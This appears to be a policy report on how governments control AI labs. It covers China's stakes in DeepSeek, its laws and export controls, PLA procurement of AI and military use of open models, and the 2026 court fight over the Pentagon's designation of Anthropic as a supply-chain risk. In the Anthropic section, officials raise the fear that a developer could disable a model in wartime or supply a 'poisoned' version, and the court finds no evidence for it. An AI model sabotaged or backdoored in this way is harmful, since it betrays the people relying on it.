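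Officials can also gain influence for very little money through "special management shares". A state body, usually an investment vehicle linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), buys about 1 per cent of a company's main operating subsidiary and receives a seat on its board. Weibo, the New York-listed social media company, told investors that the director its state shareholder appointed could veto some decisions about content and future financing. A state vehicle bought a similar stake in a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021. Both companies run large media platforms, where control over content matters much more than it does at an AI laboratory.

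DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose cheap models became famous in early 2025, is a good test of whether the state is buying into AI labs. It long refused outside capital and was funded by High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In 2026 it dropped this policy to pay for computing capacity and staff benefits. As a private company it has no routine duty to disclose its finances, so AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) relied partly on a stock-exchange notice from a luggage maker with a tiny indirect stake.

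DeepSeek's first funding round, completed by July, left its founder, Liang, in charge. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages (The Business Times, *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026). Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities (Jiang, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). State investors supplied only about 2 per cent of the money.

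They supplied about 27 per cent of the second round, in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* first reported the story, and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) repeats the figures. The round raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, including the state-owned China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. Registration records confirm several of the investors. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), China Mobile and a unit of the broker Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7 per cent of the round.

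These percentages are shares of the new money, and the state's share of the company is much smaller. The vehicle that holds the second-round investments owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. If all the state money went through it, state investors hold 27 per cent of that stake, or about 4.7 per cent of the company. The first round adds a fraction of a percentage point.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government vehicle, put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek in each funding round. In the first round, every other outside investor had to give up its votes and accept a five-year lock on its shares unless DeepSeek listed earlier. The fund was exempt from both conditions. At the reported valuation, its first stake was roughly 0.3 per cent of the company, far too little to outvote Liang. DeepSeek has not disclosed whether the second round had the same terms.

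### Permits, data and computing power

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. They must also keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values" and explain their training data to inspectors on request. Because these rules do not apply to research kept in-house, they give officials strong control over what a chatbot may say but very little over which experiments a lab runs.

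Security law goes further. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, every organisation must support and cooperate with intelligence work, and military intelligence agencies are among those that can request help. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or state security officers need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. Companies must also give special protection to "important data" and follow stricter rules for "core data", which bears on national security and the foundations of the economy. These duties would make it very hard for a lab to refuse the security services information or help, but a duty to assist with intelligence work is narrower than a duty to build a targeting system for the army.

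The Party also has its own branches inside companies. Its constitution provides for one in any company with three or more Party members, and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan includes better Party-building in private and mixed-ownership companies. Through a branch, officials can learn what a company is doing and pass on what they would like. Branches vary in how much influence they have, and the rules alone don't show how much a given branch has.

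Several bodies share control of computing power. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, helps decide where the largest data-centre clusters go, and many local governments give companies vouchers for subsidised computing time. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, so a lab that rents space in them has to make its models run on those chips.

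Labs can also buy their own chips. Eastmoney relays that people familiar with DeepSeek's second funding round said the company doubled its fundraising target partly because prices for Nvidia's advanced chips were rising. It would have had little need to do this if the state were supplying its chips.

### Selling to the state, and the law on private business

Government buyers steer companies by choosing what to pay for. Since January 2026, when domestic and foreign goods compete for a contract, officials have compared bids as if qualifying domestic products were 20 per cent cheaper. The military buys separately, and since 2015 it has opened public platforms where companies can look for tenders. To win sensitive work, a company must obtain licences and meet confidentiality rules, which CNAS describes as a serious hurdle even for companies keen to sell. By 2021, few high-tech companies outside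 the traditional defence industry had found this worthwhile, because commercial work often paid better. Contract records show newcomers since then, but under the published rules a company becomes a military supplier by applying.

The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, is the main text protecting private companies. It promises them equal access to markets and support in leading national research projects. It forbids officials to impose fees or fines without a legal basis and provides for fair compensation when the state requisitions property. It also requires private companies and their managers to support the leadership of the Communist Party. A company could use the law to object to an arbitrary fine, but its guarantees do not include a right to turn down military work.

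### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Fourteen would be banned from export, and companies would need permission to export the other 26, which would be restricted. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) describes these as ranging "from advanced large models to agents". Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance.

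The bans cover the core technology of models trained on the country's core data, and high-performance agents meant mainly for critical information infrastructure, national defence and the arms industry, or core government affairs. Rong (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the thresholds for restricting other large models. Any one of them is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
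- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- The model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The exemptions are wide. Foreign customers may still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the controls apply to deploying restricted models abroad. Technology that a company has already made public is also exempt, which Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports.

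The open-source exemption lets a company avoid much of the regime by releasing its model openly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the rules barely affect them because anyone can download their open versions. The same is true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the limit, and the controls would apply to it because Baidu keeps it closed.

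A Chinese AI company cannot easily sell itself to a foreign buyer. Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025, and in December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. New rules on outbound investment, which Rong traces partly to the Manus case, took effect on 1 July, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

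In Hogarth's terms this is a blocked foreign takeover, but with the difference that moving abroad did not put Manus out of Beijing's reach.

### Command or bargaining

During Donald Trump's first term, American officials used military-civil fusion to justify banning Huawei from American networks and to urge Microsoft and Google to stop working with Chinese counterparts. CNAS rejects as a myth the assumption, held by some in the American debate, that Chinese law forces every company to take part in military-civil fusion. It concludes that the government relies more on incentives than coercion, though it accepts that the party-state needs no law to make a company hand over technology. Kania similarly thought that leading Chinese technology companies appeared less involved in defence than their American counterparts, even though a Chinese company was unlikely to be able to resist the military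 as an American one could. Some Chinese companies were openly eager to work with the military, including Baidu, which set up a joint laboratory with a state arms conglomerate to apply AI to military command.

Under both positions, the state has the power, but they differ on how often the state uses it. Officials have reasons to use it sparingly, because companies that fear losing their technology will invest less in it, and companies with customers abroad lose business if foreigners see them as arms suppliers.

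Research on Chinese regulation also finds a good deal of bargaining. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes how the leadership, competing agencies, companies and the public all shape the rules, with long periods of leniency followed by sudden crackdowns. The 2023 generative AI rules are an example of leniency. The April draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After scholars and industry criticised this, the July version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and regulators exempted in-house research.

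The commerce ministry also consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu before the export controls, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that people in the industry had warned regulators about tighter rules. The draft then exempted online access and open models, as companies with foreign users would have wanted. The timing fits the bargaining view, although the ministry may have planned the exemptions anyway. Tang thinks local governments and companies, more than senior generals, were also behind some late additions to the five-year plan's chapter on military and civilian cooperation.

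Manus is the best evidence for the command view, because the government reversed the company's sale even after the founders had left and a buyer had agreed a price. Overall, the evidence fits a government that negotiates over the content of its rules but makes the final decision on anything it classes as national security. A company may not know in advance whether it falls into that category, and this uncertainty gives officials influence even over companies they have never given an order.

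### China's answers to the four questions

| Question | China in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | Founders and private investors own most of DeepSeek. State investors hold a small but growing minority, and the government can block a foreign buyer. |
| Who sets its goals? | Officials set national priorities and limits on content. Founders can still choose a lab's research aims, as Liang has. |
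| Does the military have assured access? | The leadership wants a dependable channel and is still building one. Security law gives intelligence agencies a right to assistance. |
| Can the company refuse? | It can decline to bid for military contracts. Refusing a direct demand from the security services is impractical. |

The answer on refusal applies to peacetime. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian property and services once it has declared a mobilisation, and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan calls for faster work on mobilisation capacity. Many democracies have similar wartime powers. The larger difference is that, before an emergency, an American company can take its government to court, while a Chinese company that did so would have little prospect of winning.

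Since Karelov wrote in 2018, China has also introduced registration for generative AI services and passed the Data Security Law, and a ministry has proposed export limits based on a model's size.

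## Contract and company records: how far China's civilian AI reaches its military

China's official plans describe a channel for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces, and military purchasing records give some idea of what has passed through it. The largest public analysis of these records, by McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024.

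### How the Georgetown study found and sorted the contracts

Each notice describes a product or service and names the winner, and about three quarters also give a price. Most report the result of competitive bidding and list up to three of the bidders. The rest announce purchases from a single supplier.

The researchers picked out the AI-related notices in three steps:

1. They searched for Chinese keywords such as "neural network", "swarm" and "target recognition".
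2. They classified each notice they found in two ways. One method checked the project's title against a longer set of keywords, some pointing towards AI and some away from it. The other had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, judge the notice against a written definition.
3. They accepted the result when the two methods agreed. When the methods disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

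The definition covered any non-medical project that might involve AI-enabled software, hardware that could carry such software, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. The title keywords included common words such as "data", "server" and "simulation". As a result, the dataset mixes language models with drones, virtual-reality trainers and logistics systems, and many of the suppliers are not AI companies in the way DeepSeek is.

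At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations and then studied the 338 organisations that had won two or more. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

### Many small private suppliers, and a few large state ones

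| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total value, where known | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The first two figures for state-owned enterprises are calculated from the study's other numbers. Among these 338 suppliers, nontraditional vendors won the largest share of the contracts, almost half, but only about 26 per cent of the money. State-owned enterprises, which make up the old arms industry, won about a quarter of the contracts and 63 per cent of the money. Price shows which suppliers the PLA trusts with large projects, but it is an imperfect guide to military importance because a cheap algorithm may matter more than an expensive simulator.

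Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA, won 114 between them. Civilian universities also won contracts. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

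iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win 20 or more contracts. Its projects included a speech translation system and a decision-support tool. Other prominent vendors were PIESAT, which processes satellite data, and the drone maker JOUAV. Sichuan Tengden comes closest to what Beijing hoped for from military-civil fusion. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and it later sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system.

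Tengden counts as a nontraditional vendor even though two provincial-level governments invested large sums in it, because the category depends on what companies report about themselves. iFlytek Digital was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, an AI company that helped build state surveillance systems. iFlytek sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives. The researchers accept that many of their nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so the 26 per cent is probably too high as an estimate of truly private business.

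The study found that nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, about the same as research institutions (61 per cent) and state-owned enterprises (63 per cent). This suggests that state firms face real competition, at least for these contracts. However, each notice lists only the three best bids, so the figures overstate every group's success rate. If nontraditional vendors finished fourth or fifth more often than the other groups, their true success rate could be lower than the others'.

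### Whether fusion brought the newcomers in

The timing is consistent with the view that the fusion strategy worked. Of the nontraditional vendors, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, the first years of fusion as a national strategy. The number of AI-related notices also rose by about 20 per cent from the last eight months of 2023 to the same months of 2024.

McFaul and colleagues nevertheless do not credit the strategy. China's civilian technology sector grew enormously over the same period, and companies that make drones or image software might have looked for military customers anyway. Companies also have their own reasons to sell to the PLA, including subsidies, a better reputation and access to later contracts that are closed to outsiders. The data begin eight years after fusion became national policy, and without similar figures from before 2015, they cannot show how much the mix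 of suppliers changed.

Other analysts are more confident. According to War on the Rocks, the reforms have produced visible results in research, including drone swarms and AI-enabled command systems, but these gains hide unresolved problems in procurement. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, concludes that fusion has sped up the PLA's modernisation but that bureaucratic delays make research harder to coordinate. Both judgements are plausible, but new weapons are weak evidence that a particular policy worked, because China was becoming richer and more technically capable anyway.

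### What public notices miss

The 2,090 notices with prices total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year, so the PLA must buy a great deal of AI that these notices do not cover. The data include no classified contracts, and a company that does well in an open tender may later receive work by private invitation. Some notices from January to April 2023 are also missing. The figures therefore describe the open and mostly low-priced end of the market, where a newcomer would be most likely to start. The state conglomerates' share of secret work could be much larger.

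An award also does not prove that the supplier delivered anything or that soldiers use it. A more serious gap for tracing the role of AI labs is that the notice names the defence company that won the contract as the supplier, even if its AI system runs on a model that DeepSeek or Alibaba built.

Requests for proposals, which the PLA issues before it chooses a supplier, fill part of this gap because they often specify the model. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) read thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 to find out what the PLA wanted for command, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what units hoped to buy, but not whether they bought it.

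### Comparison with the United States

Other countries have a reason to follow China on fusion only if it works better than what they already have. In an April 2025 paper, the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding questioned whether China integrates its civilian and military industries better than the United States. Chinese experts already thought the United States had the highest level of fusion.

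The Georgetown data cannot settle this because the researchers did not collect the same figures for the Pentagon, and a fair measure would be hard to find. Most large American arms makers are private companies, so counting private suppliers would put the United States far ahead, even though many of them sell mainly to the military. A better measure would be the share of military spending that goes to companies with mostly civilian customers. Secrecy would distort that measure, however, because the country that publishes more of its contracts would seem to have more civilian suppliers.

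According to The Cairo Review, the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use models from American labs, and Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. The article says no Chinese lab is known to have comparable ties. On this evidence, frontier AI labs are closer to the military in the United States than in China.

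In *Back to the Future* (2025), Tai Ming Cheung sees China moving towards much tighter integration of its civilian and defence economies. He points to Xi's calls to prepare for "extreme" circumstances and to the growing number of defence-industry figures in top bodies such as the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. This integration is one of the main goals of a militarisation that he expects to accelerate over the next decade. His evidence concerns the leadership's aims and appointments, so it is compatible with the view that China currently lags behind the United States in practice.

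### The Pentagon's list and the claim of no evidence

The Cairo Review claims there is "no evidence" that Chinese labs "have been deeply involved in the Chinese military-industrial complex". The American government appears to disagree. In June 2026 the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* included Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and the search company Baidu, which develops ERNIE. The list also includes the car maker BYD, the games and messaging company Tencent and the AI company SenseTime. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* notes that the list now covers well-known companies that are not state-owned and that few people would think of as defence companies.

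The notice gives a legal ground for each entry, and for the AI companies these grounds are thin.

| Company | Grounds in the notice |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime | Indirect affiliation with the commission that manages state-owned companies; affiliation with the industry ministry |
| BYD | The same kinds of affiliation, and a location in, or link to, a military-civil fusion zone |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |
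| Unitree | Indirect ownership by the state-assets commission; government help through a "Little Giant" award |
| JOUAV | Direct affiliation with the industry ministry and the PLA; a "Little Giant" award; a location in a fusion zone |

Under the American law behind the list, a company counts as contributing to military-civil fusion if it is affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry oversees the Seven Sons universities, but its main work is regulating civilian industry and telecommunications, so a large technology company could hardly avoid dealing with it. The notice mentions no weapon, military contract or service to the PLA for Alibaba or Baidu. The Pentagon does allege a link between Tencent and the PLA, but the notice doesn't specify it. The Pentagon may have classified evidence for these entries, since it has to publish only the unclassified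 part of its list.

The list also serves a different purpose, keeping risky suppliers out of the US military, which gives the Pentagon good reason to make the list broad. According to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*, it covers 188 companies, and from 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with any of them. The original law attached no immediate consequences to a listing, according to the American law firm Holland & Knight (2026), although listed companies run a higher risk of export and investment restrictions. Diplomacy may have affected the timing. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon published a version in February and withdrew it minutes later without explanation, shortly before an expected visit by President Trump to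 China.

The contract records show that the list is a poor guide to which companies supply the military. Of the three nontraditional vendors that the Georgetown study describes as the most successful, only JOUAV is on the list. iFlytek Digital, which has 20 contracts, and PIESAT are absent, as are the leading labs DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. A company can supply the military and still be left off, because the law covers only companies that operate in the United States.

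The list therefore does little to refute The Cairo Review. Baidu's joint laboratory with a state arms conglomerate is better counter-evidence because Baidu chose to set it up, and it makes "no evidence" too strong for the industry as a whole. The claim holds up better for younger labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, if "deeply involved" means working directly with the armed forces.

### Military use of models that anyone can download

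The PLA clearly wants to use those labs' models. In their 2026 article McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack".
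- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, to support physics modelling with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen.
- In August 2025 a unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- Other requests sought DeepSeek models for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack".

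Counts of procurement requests involving DeepSeek vary widely. A Reuters review found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. An American official told Reuters of more than 150, a figure that NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* repeats. The official's count included other parts of the defence industry as well as the PLA, which may explain some of the difference. None of these figures measures how many systems are in use, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built (BusinessWorld).

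None of this requires DeepSeek's cooperation. Most Chinese labs publish their models' parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. A defence company can adapt a downloaded model, install it on a military network and sell the finished system to the PLA. The developer doesn't have to sign anything, be paid or know about it. Cheung and Lau find that defence companies have won contracts of this kind. The laboratory that wanted sixteen chips fits this pattern, because it asked for hardware to run the models on its own premises.

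The Chinese military's use of a model does not prove that the developer cooperated with it, and foreign models are the clearest example. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have adapted foreign language models as well as Chinese ones. Few people would conclude that the foreign developers had cooperated with the PLA. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models the Chinese military later used. If contributing to a model that the military later adopts counts as military involvement, Nvidia would count as involved too.

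In June 2025 a senior State Department official made a more serious accusation against DeepSeek, telling Reuters that it had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China's military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying that this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models. According to NDTV, the official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Such services would be real cooperation and would count directly against The Cairo Review's claim. But the official published no contract or other supporting document, and Reuters could not verify the procurement figures. DeepSeek did not reply when Reuters asked about military use of its models for a later review. The accusation may be true, but the public evidence shows only that the PLA wants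 DeepSeek's models and that defence companies build on them.

A downloaded model is still less useful to an army than a lab's active help, because the developer's engineers know how the model was trained and could adapt it to military data or fix it when it fails. Cheung and Lau report that PLA experts want to build DeepSeek into the entire chain from surveillance to command. Defence companies may be able to do this without DeepSeek's help, but the more closely the PLA ties its systems to a single family of models, the more it will want help from their developer.

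### Competition among the labs

China's private companies are competing hard at the AI frontier, whereas Karelov imagined the state and private business pooling their AI resources. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all build large general-purpose models, duplicating a great deal of expensive work that a pooled national programme would try to do once. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial labs rather than the government develop the country's most capable models. The Cairo Review describes "intense competition" across four cities and argues that the labs depend on it, as well as on elite engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment.

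Open publication makes the competition fiercer, because each lab can study its rivals' best work. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Chinese labs also charge far less than their foreign competitors. In Luong's account, openness has helped the labs stay close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power.

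Open release is a kind of pooling, since each lab can use what the others publish. But foreigners can use it too, and no ministry has to assign the work. The Chinese government supports open release, which fits its aim of spreading AI through the economy, but the labs also have commercial reasons to publish. For example, a newcomer can win users quickly by giving its model away.

Competition also limits what any one lab could achieve by refusing to help the PLA. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its models, defence companies could switch to Qwen or another open model and lose little. The government therefore has less reason to take over a lab. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider tougher measures if a lab became strategically indispensable and resisted state guidance, but no lab is indispensable while several offer similar models.

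### Whether China fits the model that others are said to copy

China fits Karelov's description best in drones, sensors and military software. Tengden combined an engineer from the state arms industry, provincial government money and a military customer, which is very close to what Karelov meant by pooling. JOUAV and PIESAT also sell both civilian and military products. But even in these fields, the old state suppliers won most of the known money, some 45 years after Deng began trying to bring civilian and military industry together.

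Military-civil fusion describes the frontier labs much less well. Private companies lead the work and compete with one another, and the public record contains little sign that military needs decide what they research. The PLA can still download their open models. Karelov predicted that other countries would have to fuse their civilian and military sectors to match what China had gained, but downloading open models, the PLA's easiest route to frontier AI, doesn't depend on fusion. A French or Indian defence ministry could download the same models without any change in the law. A country that copied China's fusion commissions and demonstration zones would gain little from them if its own labs kept their best models closed.

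China's arrangement could move closer to the nationalisation model if more of its labs stopped releasing their AI models openly. Baidu already keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed, and Alibaba or DeepSeek might do the same if giving models away stopped making commercial sense. The PLA would then need a contract, a negotiated arrangement or an order to use the best Chinese models, and a lab's willingness to cooperate would matter far more than it does now.

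## Case reports: American AI companies in conflict with their government

The US government has responded very differently to two American companies that refused military work. In 2018, after its staff protested, Google announced that it would let its Pentagon contract for Project Maven lapse. The contract had an end date, so Google needed nobody's permission to leave. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, and the government did not penalise Google. In 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, refused the Pentagon only two uses of its technology, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

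### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The most detailed public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on 27 August. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

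Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning fully autonomous weapons. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would probably not have known if officers had broken the terms. It also could not alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon had installed.

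In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. In a section calling for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", his AI strategy memorandum ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The memorandum bound officials, not companies, so a supplier could still decline to sell. But suppliers had previously been able to negotiate their own limits on military use, and under the new policy the only limits would be those already in law.

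The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses a tool it has bought. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also worried that an officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to ask the company for an exception to either limit. He said its leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get one. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier that can withhold or change critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

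Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first is an engineering judgement, and a manufacturer may well know better than its customer where a product fails. The second is partly a complaint about gaps in the law, which Congress could fill. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

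### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

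Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders that serve national defence and fill them before any others. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government pays for the goods, and the company's ownership does not change. The Act also allows the government to finance production of scarce goods and collect information from industry. President Biden used the power to collect information in 2023, in an executive order that, as The Cairo Review recounts, required developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government.

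Hegseth's threat went further, and its legal basis was uncertain. The Act clearly allows the government to have its orders filled first, but it is less clear that the government can also change the terms of sale. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, since they had been in its military contracts from the start. The Pentagon could have answered that a restriction on how an army fights is not an ordinary commercial term. No court has settled the point, because Hegseth never issued an order under the Act.

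Judge Lin later treated the threat as evidence against him. To invoke the Act, he would have had to call Anthropic essential to national security, but a few days later he called it a danger to national security. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. Such dependence would be a reason to secure the supply or replace it gradually, but it does not explain why an ordinary software company should also lose its trade with defence contractors.

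### The penalties

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company failed to help during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it.

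Several agencies began removing Claude within hours. The formal paperwork followed. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws:

- **Section 3252**, which Congress enacted in 2010, lets him keep a supplier out of national-security computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.
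- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act** of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power to exclude suppliers. Its definition of supply-chain risk covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

Both laws came from worries about foreign interference in American computer systems. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) cites China's Huawei as an example of a company that had previously received the designation.

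The government justified the section 3252 designation solely with a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, after the two social media posts. Michael called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Yet on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the two laws have different routes of appeal. A company can challenge a section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal court, and Anthropic chose one in California. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 Act gave the company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

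The California court acted first. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. The government took the case to the appeals court for the western states, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington. On 27 August Judge Lin gave her final ruling, largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that:

- The government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, which violated the First Amendment's protection of speech.
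- It had given the company no chance to respond before imposing the penalties, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
- Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and officials had not followed the required procedure.
- Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Much of Judge Lin's reasoning rested on how little evidence the government had. By August its lawyers no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off in wartime, and instead argued that the company could supply a "poisoned" later version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and the lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. In April officials had also begun discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model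 with strong cybersecurity abilities. Judge Lin thought these discussions were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Judge Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had no legal power to order agencies to stop using its products. That argument goes back to the Supreme Court's rejection of President Truman's steel seizure in 1952. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She also emphasised that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and lawfully end its contracts, so her ruling protects a company from punishment for its speech but does not entitle it to a government contract on its own terms.

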